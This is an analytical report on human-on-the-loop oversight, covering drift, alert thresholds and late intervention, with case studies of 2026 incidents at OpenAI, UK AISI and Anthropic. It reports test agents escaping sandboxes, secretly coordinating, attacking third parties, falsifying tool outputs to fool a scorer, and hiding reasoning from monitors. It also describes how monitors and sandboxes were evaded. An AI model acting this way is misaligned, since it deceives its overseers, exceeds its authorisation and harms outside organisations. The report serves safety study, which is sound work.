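# How human-on-the-loop oversight can fail: drift, unclear thresholds and late intervention

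## What human-on-the-loop oversight is and how it is expected to fail

In human-on-the-loop oversight, a system acts without waiting for approval while a supervisor, who may be one person or a team, monitors it and can correct or stop it. The system may be a car, a weapon, a trading program or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes many steps and uses tools to pursue a goal someone has set. In human-in-the-loop oversight, by contrast, the system cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. Nobody can intervene in an out-of-the-loop system while it acts.

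A car changing lanes on a motorway can illustrate all three arrangements. The driver is in the loop if the car plans the manoeuvre but stays in its lane until the driver presses a button. The driver is on the loop if the car changes lanes by itself while the driver watches the road and can take the wheel. Everyone is out of the loop if the car changes lanes by itself and has no wheel, pedals or remote link.

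The labels apply to tasks more than to whole machines. CNAS (2015), a defence think tank in Washington, proposed classifying each task by whether a person does it, the machine does it under human supervision, or the machine does it and the person cannot intervene. One vehicle can have tasks of all three kinds. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to intervene.

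### Where the phrase comes from

Engineers called the middle arrangement supervisory control before the military had a name for it. A computer runs a machine or plant from moment to moment, and a human operator reads information from the computer and occasionally changes its instructions. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) equates supervisory control with having a "man on the loop", where the loop is the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The planners expected that by 2047 computers would shorten that cycle to micro- or nanoseconds, and that people would move from being in the loop to monitoring how the machine carries out certain decisions. They also wanted people to keep the ability to override an aircraft instantaneously, which conflicts with cycles that short. If one cycle takes a microsecond, the aircraft completes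 500,000 of them in half a second, which is fast for a person to notice something, judge it and react.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into the same three classes. The Pentagon's 2012 directive called the middle class "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems", as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted in a review of the policy. But Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. One system that raised this doubt was the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch quotes the robotic warfare writer Peter Singer, according to whom the operator has half a second to veto the machine's decision, and few operators are willing to challenge what they see as its better judgement. That operator is on the loop by definition,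 but the veto may give them very little control in practice.

### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux think the spatial metaphor of being "in" or "on" the loop obscures more than it reveals, and they replace it with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but the person could step in from outside to prevent, modify or override it. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

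A well-known scale of automation levels shows the difference. At level five, the computer executes a suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. On the scale, this is one more step in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the person has, because a person who doesn't respond now allows the action instead of blocking it.

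When a supervisor stops paying attention at a gate, the process halts and people tend to notice, whereas at a switch it keeps running exactly as it would under careful watch. Baum and Laux point out that a supervisor who pays attention but does not intervene makes no causal difference to that output, although they would have caught a bad one. A long period without interventions is therefore weak evidence that anyone was watching.

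They also divide on-the-loop oversight by its timing. Synchronous oversight happens in real time, and the supervisor can step in before a particular output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, the supervisor reviews logs or audits afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future. Anticipatory oversight means setting limits in advance and revising them based on what the system then does. For example, nobody can correct an emergency braking manoeuvre while it is happening, but a person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. A review counts as synchronous if it comes before the output takes effect, even after a delay, as when an office holds back a day's decisions until somebody has reviewed the batch.

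In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) report a field study of asynchronous oversight. They followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. The tutors read conversation logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, so a bad explanation had reached the student before any tutor saw it. The researchers used the tutors' collected feedback to update the model only once. Tutors complained that the work was repetitive and that they could not see whether their interventions mattered.

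Only synchronous oversight can stop a given action, so the predictions about late intervention apply mainly to it. Asynchronous reviewers use aggregated records, and a month of these may clearly show a gradual shift that no one could spot on a live screen.

### The chain from deviation to stop

A deviation is any difference between what a system does and what its operators meant it to do. A supervisor can prevent harm from a deviation only if it leaves a signal, such as a sensor reading or a log entry, and the signal crosses the alert threshold, the reading at which a monitor notifies the supervisor. The supervisor must then judge whether the deviation has reached the intervention threshold, the point at which the supervisor should pause or stop the system. Finally, the pause or stop must take effect before the harm becomes irreversible.

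Human-on-the-loop oversight fails if any step in the chain fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out preconditions that closely match these steps. The relevant information must be available, and supervisors must detect it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the authority and skill to act, and an intervention must exist that works in the circumstances. Supervisors may lack the information they need because it is hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of mechanical failure, in which a stop button malfunctions, and one of human failure, in which watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

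A system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody built in a mechanism for handing the decision to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists the idea that the system itself will alert someone to a problem as one of the flawed assumptions about oversight.

Every link also takes time. The detection delay runs from the deviation to the alert, the decision delay from the alert to the decision to act, and the stopping delay from that decision until the system has stopped. Oversight can prevent the harm only if

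detection delay + decision delay + stopping delay < time from deviation to irreversible harm.

Suppose the car from the motorway veers towards a barrier one metre away, moving sideways at half a metre per second. The time to harm is two seconds. A lane monitor alerts the driver once the car is 30 centimetres off its line, which takes 0.6 seconds. The driver needs one second to look up and decide, and the steering needs another half second to end the sideways movement. The delays add up to 2.1 seconds and the car hits the barrier, even though the monitor worked, the driver responded and the steering did its job. With an alert at 20 centimetres the sum falls to 1.9 seconds, and the car stops five centimetres short. (These figures are invented. In real cases the right-hand side of the inequality is often the least certain part, because people may not know which action they will be unable to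 undo.)

Each of the three predicted failures occurs at a particular point in this chain. Drift is a deviation that builds up so gradually that no single step looks wrong, and it breaks the link between deviation and alert. A monitor compares new behaviour with a baseline, its record of normal behaviour. If the baseline keeps updating from recent data, it shifts along with the system, and the monitor may never detect the drift. Gaube and colleagues count this among the operational difficulties of overseeing AI, since the signals can shift over time or emerge only in aggregate.

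Unclear thresholds delay decisions. If nobody has settled how large a deviation justifies stopping the system, a supervisor who receives an alert looks for more evidence or waits for someone else to decide. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers.

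Late intervention happens when the combined delays are too long, which can occur even when every step works. The other two failures also tend to cause it, since a slow alert and a hesitant decision both use time needed for the stop. Real incidents are therefore hard to classify, and saying that the supervisor acted too late explains little unless it is clear which delay used up the time.

### Misses and false alarms

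In the car example, tightening the alert threshold from 30 centimetres to 20 catches real trouble sooner, but it also causes more false alarms, because cars wander a little within their lanes all the time.

Signal detection theory, developed to study how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise, describes this trade-off. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to the supervision of AI. At any reading, a real deviation is either present or absent, and the monitor either alerts or stays silent. Two of the four possible outcomes are correct, and the other two are errors. A miss is a real deviation with no alert, and a false alarm is an alert with no real deviation.

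The theory separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a detector tells signal from noise. The criterion is how much evidence the detector requires before it responds. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) treats this distinction as central to evaluating AI decision aids, because measures such as accuracy do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence the user requires. In the simplest version of the model, readings during normal operation follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and readings during a real deviation follow the same curve shifted up by d′. With d′ = 2, the error rates are as follows.

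| Alert threshold | False alarms (share of normal readings) | Misses (share of real deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50.0% |

As the table shows, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the monitor needs better information. If d′ rises to 3, a threshold of 2.0 still produces false alarms on 2.3% of normal readings, but misses fall from 50% to 15.9%.

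The problem is worse when real deviations are rare. If only one of 1,000 readings is a real deviation, with d′ = 2 and a threshold of 1.0, the supervisor can expect about 159 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 2.0 cuts them to about 23, but creates an even chance of missing the deviation. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

False alarms can also lead to missed hazards. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that frequent nuisance alerts can lead operators to switch a system off. It cites a study of software that pulls fighter jets up before they hit the ground, in which one pilot thought pilots would probably disable the software after a single mistake.

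On-the-loop oversight has two detectors in series, a monitor and a human, which may use different thresholds for what counts as a deviation. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives each its own sensitivity and its own threshold. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best policy for the human is to lean towards accepting a signal when the machine has alerted and towards rejecting it when the machine has not. This is sensible on average, but when the monitor misses a deviation, the lack of an alert gives the supervisor a reason to discount anything odd they notice, so the human check is weakest in the cases the monitor has missed.

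### Why designers choose it anyway

Speed is the oldest reason for choosing supervision over prior approval. Hobbs and Li consider prior approval suitable when there is plenty of time between decisions, as in planning a trajectory, and supervision suitable when people may not decide fast enough. The central weakness of this arrangement is probably that designers remove people from the approval step because they are too slow, then rely on the same people to react quickly enough in an emergency. Those people may also be out of practice, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation".

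No staff can approve every message or tool call from a large number of agents, and Faas and colleagues expect delayed review of large volumes of AI interactions to become more common because it scales. People who must approve every output can also start approving by routine, without scrutiny, which is often called approval fatigue or rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux argue that such a person is in the loop yet provides no meaningful oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux read as requiring a working switch and a supervisor prepared to use it. They think a well-built switch may protect people better than perfunctory approval. That seems right, but the protection would still depend on the links and delays described above.

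The first reasons to expect human oversight to fail came from other kinds of automation. Gaube and colleagues trace the research to aviation, nuclear power, industrial production and autonomous weapons. The EDPS illustrates its warnings with cases such as a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash in 2016 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Large cases involving AI agents became public only in 2026, including the July incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

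## The warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. On July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI worked out that the intruders were its own agents. Its staff had several chances to act before the intrusion began. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, on-call staff traced an alert to the agents' test, and on July 5, responders found that agents had taken over an internal server.

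The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the intruders ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and also used that service as a message board.

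This was a limited form of human-on-the-loop oversight. Agents issued commands without anyone's approval, an automated security tool monitored the network, and on-call staff received its alerts and could have a run stopped. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but was not running them on these evaluations, according to its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the technical report.

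The safeguards that come with customers' versions were off as well. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said this was intentional because the test was meant to find the limits of what the models could do. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The case therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary deployments. It is better evidence of how people handle warnings, because someone who gets an alert about a commercial product has to make the same kind of judgement.

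### Late May: a team sees the message board

An agent left the first message on May 12, during a training run. Its task depended on a file it could not reach, so it asked whether another agent could upload the file. Other agents found the message and added their own. On May 26, agents reached the open internet through the package service for the first time. OpenAI reports that around the same time, an internal team observed instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board.

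The messages went undetected for about two weeks, and the internet access for at most a few days. OpenAI has not named the team, and its account does not cover whom the team then told or whether anyone considered stopping the training run. The leaders who handled the next serious incident, in early July, did not know about the message board.

Mowshowitz wrote in *What Happened*, an early-August account of the incident, that OpenAI did not notice the message board or the internet access in May. The public had this picture for three weeks in August, until the technical report corrected it. People had noticed, but what they saw did not reach those who could have acted on it. This changes the remedy, since better monitors would be the obvious answer if nobody had noticed.

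There is no sign that a written threshold applied. As late as August 26, OpenAI was still developing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, and unauthorised coordination between agents was one of its examples. Stopping in May would have delayed some experimental models that OpenAI did not plan to release. It was probably also the cheapest moment to stop. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of the persistent prototype's training to June 11, 16 days after agents first reached the internet, and notes that the new model could benefit from messages left by earlier ones. (OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication grew more severe during training while its overall rate stayed roughly flat.)

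Staff may have had another warning at around this time. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months using a largely dormant programming wiki as a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Independent researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred from this circumstantial evidence that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI has confirmed the incident, but its statement did not say when the company learned of it, and Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked for the date in a letter to the company's chief executive in September. If the researchers are right, OpenAI ended its agents' use of the wiki while another unauthorised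 message board stayed open inside its own package service.

### June 27: on-call staff let the test continue

On June 26 agents gave themselves administrator rights over the package service. The next day a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program checks machines on a network for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to agents in an ExploitGym run. The agents were using the package service as an improvised message board and to get into the rest of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

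Oversight worked until people had to decide whether to intervene. The agents' activity left a signal, the monitor sent an alert within about a day of the takeover, and people reviewed the alert and traced it to the right test. They then judged that the deviation fell below their threshold for intervening, whatever that was.

Nobody outside the company knows why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that hostile network activity looks normal in a test that asks agents to hack things. In signal detection theory, this means the readings for normal and dangerous runs overlap heavily, so a port sweep is weak evidence of danger. That explains why staff might have discounted the sweep, but not the message board, which was much stronger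 evidence because these agents had no legitimate reason to communicate at all.

On June 29, two days after the alert, the agents ran their own code on the package service for the first time. They continued to use the service as administrators until July 4.

OpenAI has not said what it would have lost by stopping the run. An evaluation can be repeated, so the direct loss would probably have been some computing time and a delay. Staff may also have been under pressure to avoid delays. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report from September 29. According to that report, two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn that new models were not properly monitored during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Nothing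 public connects that exchange to the advice of June 27, but on-call staff in such a company could reasonably expect stopping a run to be unpopular.

### July 5 to 7: repair and restart

Late on July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the package service offline. OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert, and on July 5 responders opened a security incident. This time they found an unauthorised user account and changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the service down the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's maker.

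This was a quick and competent response to a broken server, but an incomplete response to the agents. OpenAI writes that the message board and the significance of the communication between agents "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The responders closed the routes they knew of, and rebuilding the service wiped the board only as a side effect. Anyone who had compared the May sighting, the June finding and the July takeover would have seen agents repeatedly looking for ways around their restrictions.

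The agents also still had a reason to look for others. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. When the agents later built a new message board, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. OpenAI's reconstructed timeline includes three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on July 6. It is unclear whether anyone noticed them at the time.

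Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By six minutes past midnight UTC on July 8, agents were back on the public internet.

The decision to restart the evaluations deserves as much attention as the earlier decision not to stop. The evaluations were already paused, so caution required only extending the pause. OpenAI seems to have treated the repair of the service as enough reason to resume. A stricter condition might have required that someone could explain what the agents had been doing and would be able to see if they tried it again.

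The two documents that OpenAI published on August 26 differ slightly on how much blame the failure to respond sooner deserves. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have".

Nobody outside OpenAI has verified this account of who knew what. The main external source on the incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It covers what the agents did, mostly between July 7 and July 13. Its scope excluded the events of May and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises the investigation's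 terms, under which three people had six days on site and OpenAI decided what they could see.

### July 8 to 20: the breach and its discovery

Over 50 agents had joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message on July 8, and METR counted roughly 1,200 by July 13, of whom about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On July 10 an agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online. At 04:38 UTC on July 11 agents extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's production machines, and by 16:07 they were running commands there.

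OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between July 5 and July 19, so detection failed for the breach itself, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, is right to call the monitoring inadequate. OpenAI's supervisors also had no part in ending the intrusion. Many agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons that METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13.

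WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, argues that the failure was human, and that OpenAI's own presentation at the Black Hat conference in August dispelled the idea that the agents' speed was to blame. The attack's timeline mostly supports this. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds on average. Nobody could have approved actions at that rate, but a person had days to stop the whole run. Speed did matter once the agents were inside. They went from running code in a single place to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours, so a supervisor who checked once a day could have missed that entire phase.

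Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected.

On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving the package service, part of a different set of actions directed at OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents stole internal access tokens and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, one agent completed the hacking task it had originally been given in the evaluation.

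The alert arrived at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of June 27 and July 5 also came on weekends. OpenAI has not said whether the timing slowed its response.

OpenAI staff discovered the link to Hugging Face almost by accident. While cleaning up on July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Willison recounts that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. By then, The Decoder notes, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI.

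### The delays and the price of stopping

For each signal, the table gives the time until the breach and the time until OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19. Here, the breach begins with the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets.

| Signal | Time before the breach | Time until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting in late May (counted from May 26) | 46 days | 54 days |
| Port-sweep alert, June 27 | 14 days | 22 days |
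| Outage and takeover, July 5 | 5 days 9 hours | 13 days 22 hours |
| Alert about OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | none (8 days after) | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The repair on July 5 kept agents off the internet for only about two days, and the evaluations were paused for much of that time. Someone could still count it as the first effective action, which would cut the first two delays to 40 days and 8 days.

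The first three signals arrived early enough to stop the runs before the harm. In the inequality from the previous section, the time to harm was 46 days, 14 days and more than 5 days, respectively. Stopping the runs would have taken hours, or a few days at worst, so almost all of the delay came from deciding to stop them. OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym launches by July 20, but it reported only on July 23 that the prototype's whole model family had been shut down, and it found one more version running on July 29.

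A simple calculation shows how a reasonable person might set the threshold for that decision. Let C be the cost of a pause, H the cost of the harm if the deviation is real and nobody intervenes, and p the probability that it is real. If a pause would prevent the harm, it is worth making whenever

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H.

If a pause costs $1 million and a breach $100 million (both figures are invented), a supervisor should pause whenever the probability of a breach is above 1%, even if 98 in 100 alerts are false alarms. OpenAI has not published the real costs, but it reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research". After the breach, it paused reinforcement learning, a main stage of training, on the latest models it planned to deploy, and moved staff to security and alignment work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Rerunning one evaluation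 in June would probably have cost far less.

The calculation assumes that a pause prevents the harm, but the pause of July 5 to 7 did not, because OpenAI restarted the tests without dealing with the agents' behaviour. It also assumes that C and H fall on the same person. An on-call responder has to explain an unnecessary pause to colleagues the next morning, while most of the harm from a breach falls on Hugging Face and OpenAI as a whole. Responders will therefore tend to set the threshold too high unless somebody else sets it for them.

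### OpenAI's new rules for alerts

In August, OpenAI announced changes that address the decision. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a monitor detects something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.

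If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This new rule reverses the burden of proof that applied on June 27, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor still has a switch, but an unresolved alert is meant to stop the run as a gate would.

A person still has to stop the work when an issue is unresolved, so CyberScoop's article on the report overstates the rule when it says that unresolved issues will "automatically pause the work". OpenAI is working on a system that would terminate evaluations when paged staff do not respond, and says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It is also building tools to halt runs across the company by type of agent, workload or test, which should make stopping them faster.

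OpenAI is also drawing up triggers, graded by severity, that define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security. It is specifying who may make decisions such as pausing a run, isolating a system, notifying affected outsiders and approving a restart.

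These rules would have helped to different degrees with the earlier signals. The triggers would have covered the sighting in late May, when agents were coordinating and crossing a boundary. OpenAI intends the protocol to apply to what employees notice as well as to automated alerts. A named person with authority over restarts might have asked harder questions on July 7. On July 19, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the timeline records the theft of the 956 secrets.

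June 27 is the hardest case because it depends on what counts as a false positive. Staff knew the port sweep was real, so they would have had to pause the run if an alert is false only when the activity did not happen. But if an alert is also false when the activity happened but seems harmless, the same people could have given the same advice within half an hour. The list of triggers reduces this ambiguity by making coordination between agents a reason to escalate in itself, though staff would still have to decide how severe it was.

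### Would the new monitor have prevented the breach?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach. This is credible, partly because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised. To give a day's warning of the first theft of secrets, the monitoring would have had to raise an alert by 04:38 UTC on July 10, when agents had already been on the internet for more than 52 hours.

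Staff would also have had enough time. If they had spent 30 minutes assessing the page, at least 23 and a half hours would have remained to carry out the stop.

But the test was run in hindsight, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* explains that OpenAI tuned its monitors for the review to better catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It is unclear whether the deployed version includes that tuning. If it does, the monitor's success on the July transcripts is weak evidence of how well it would catch new kinds of misconduct. METR did not check the claim because safeguards were outside its remit.

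The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because OpenAI has not published one. METR reports that the July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. At a hypothetical error rate of one run in 1,000, a monitor would wrongly page staff 20 times over 20,000 runs. Clearing those pages could take up to ten hours, at half an hour each. Every page that staff failed to clear would pause a run. Under that load, staff might become quick to declare alerts false, which would make the rule much less effective.

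The agents' records may also be less reliable than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI supplied. The cases METR noticed were small tests, the transcripts showed the steps for setting up the deception, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Even so, a monitor that relied only on recorded actions could have been misled.

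A larger problem with the claim is that OpenAI's staff already had ample warning. The monitor would have given them just over a day, whereas the June 27 alert gave them two weeks and the July 5 outage gave them more than five days. If the new system does prevent the next breach, the rule to pause when in doubt will probably have contributed more than paging staff earlier.

The claim also applies only to the July models. In September OpenAI released Astra, a more capable model. Nolan reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. According to Blumenthal's letter, Astra also showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. The same monitor might page staff later for such a model, or not at all.

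## Agents that acted unseen in cyber tests at AISI and Anthropic

OpenAI's staff received warnings and let the runs continue. In two other sets of cyber tests, agents targeted real people and companies without the testers' knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took about three days to notice, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took months.

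Both were running capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Formally the tests had human-on-the-loop oversight, since staff could end a run whenever they liked, but hardly anyone was watching. AISI had no monitor for the evaluation itself. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally just ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. (A transcript is the record of what an agent wrote and did during a run.)

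### AISI took days to notice and an hour to stop

UK AISI ran its challenge 122 times, with seven models on two simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* records 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 runs between July 25 and July 28, 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's 34.5-hour timeline of that run.

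On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. (On July 19, OpenAI had needed more than five hours just to begin stopping its runs.)

AISI has not published the hour of the first unsanctioned action. If it happened on July 25, the detection delay was between 2 and 3.5 days, roughly 50 to 80 times as long as the decision and stopping delays combined. Responding twice as fast after detection would have saved AISI at most half an hour.

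The alert was also partly luck. The tool that raised it monitored AISI's network for suspicious traffic in general, and it reacted to the route the agent had taken around a restriction on a code-sharing site. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. Staff learned the full extent of the problem only afterwards, by searching all the transcripts with automated tools and expert readers. AISI blames the late detection on the lack of "monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran", which it thinks could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

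People outside the test noticed the code independently. A member of the public grew suspicious, opened it in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent then posted denials, so it was still running when the warning appeared. The warning had no obvious route to AISI, because the agent was posing as ordinary users and nothing linked them to a government test. A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

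Late detection may also have made the incident larger. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Stopping the test at the first unsanctioned action would have prevented that.

To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat a solvable task as impossible within its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

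That explains much of the behaviour, though agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. It doesn't excuse the lack of a monitor, which was one of the few safeguards AISI could still have used with the filters off and the internet open. Its staff had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and AISI admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

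### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

OpenAI's July 21 disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations. Staff began the review on July 23, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by July 24. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs. The models attacked the same company in four of those six runs.

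The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went undetected for between 85 and 114 days, even though the search took only about a day. Anthropic could have found it that month but had no particular reason to look. None of the three affected organisations had raised the alarm. Anthropic could initially reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the agents in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to human error. As at AISI, the models ran without the safeguards of the public versions.

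In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the agents had said they believed the targets were simulated. It partly withdrew this view in September, after studying the transcripts for longer. It concluded that the agents' reasoning had been biased, because they kept explaining away strong evidence that the systems were real.

In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR to review found a set that the July scan had missed. One of those runs, from January 2026, was a fourth incident. The agent, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. Anyone following the run would have seen that something was wrong, but nobody was following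 it, and the agent went on to break into a third party's machine. The run ended when the agent reached its text limit.

| Case | First known deviation | Detection | Detection delay | From detection to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | 2 to 3.5 days | under 1 hour |
| Anthropic, earliest case in the first scan | April | July 24 | 85 to 114 days | run already over |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | about 6 to 8 months | run already over |

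### How often it happened

Agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of AISI's 122 runs (8.2%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one to GPT-5.6 Sol (2.9% of its 35). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but each had only about nine runs. A model that took such actions as often as Mythos 5 would still have roughly a one-in-eight chance of taking none in nine runs.

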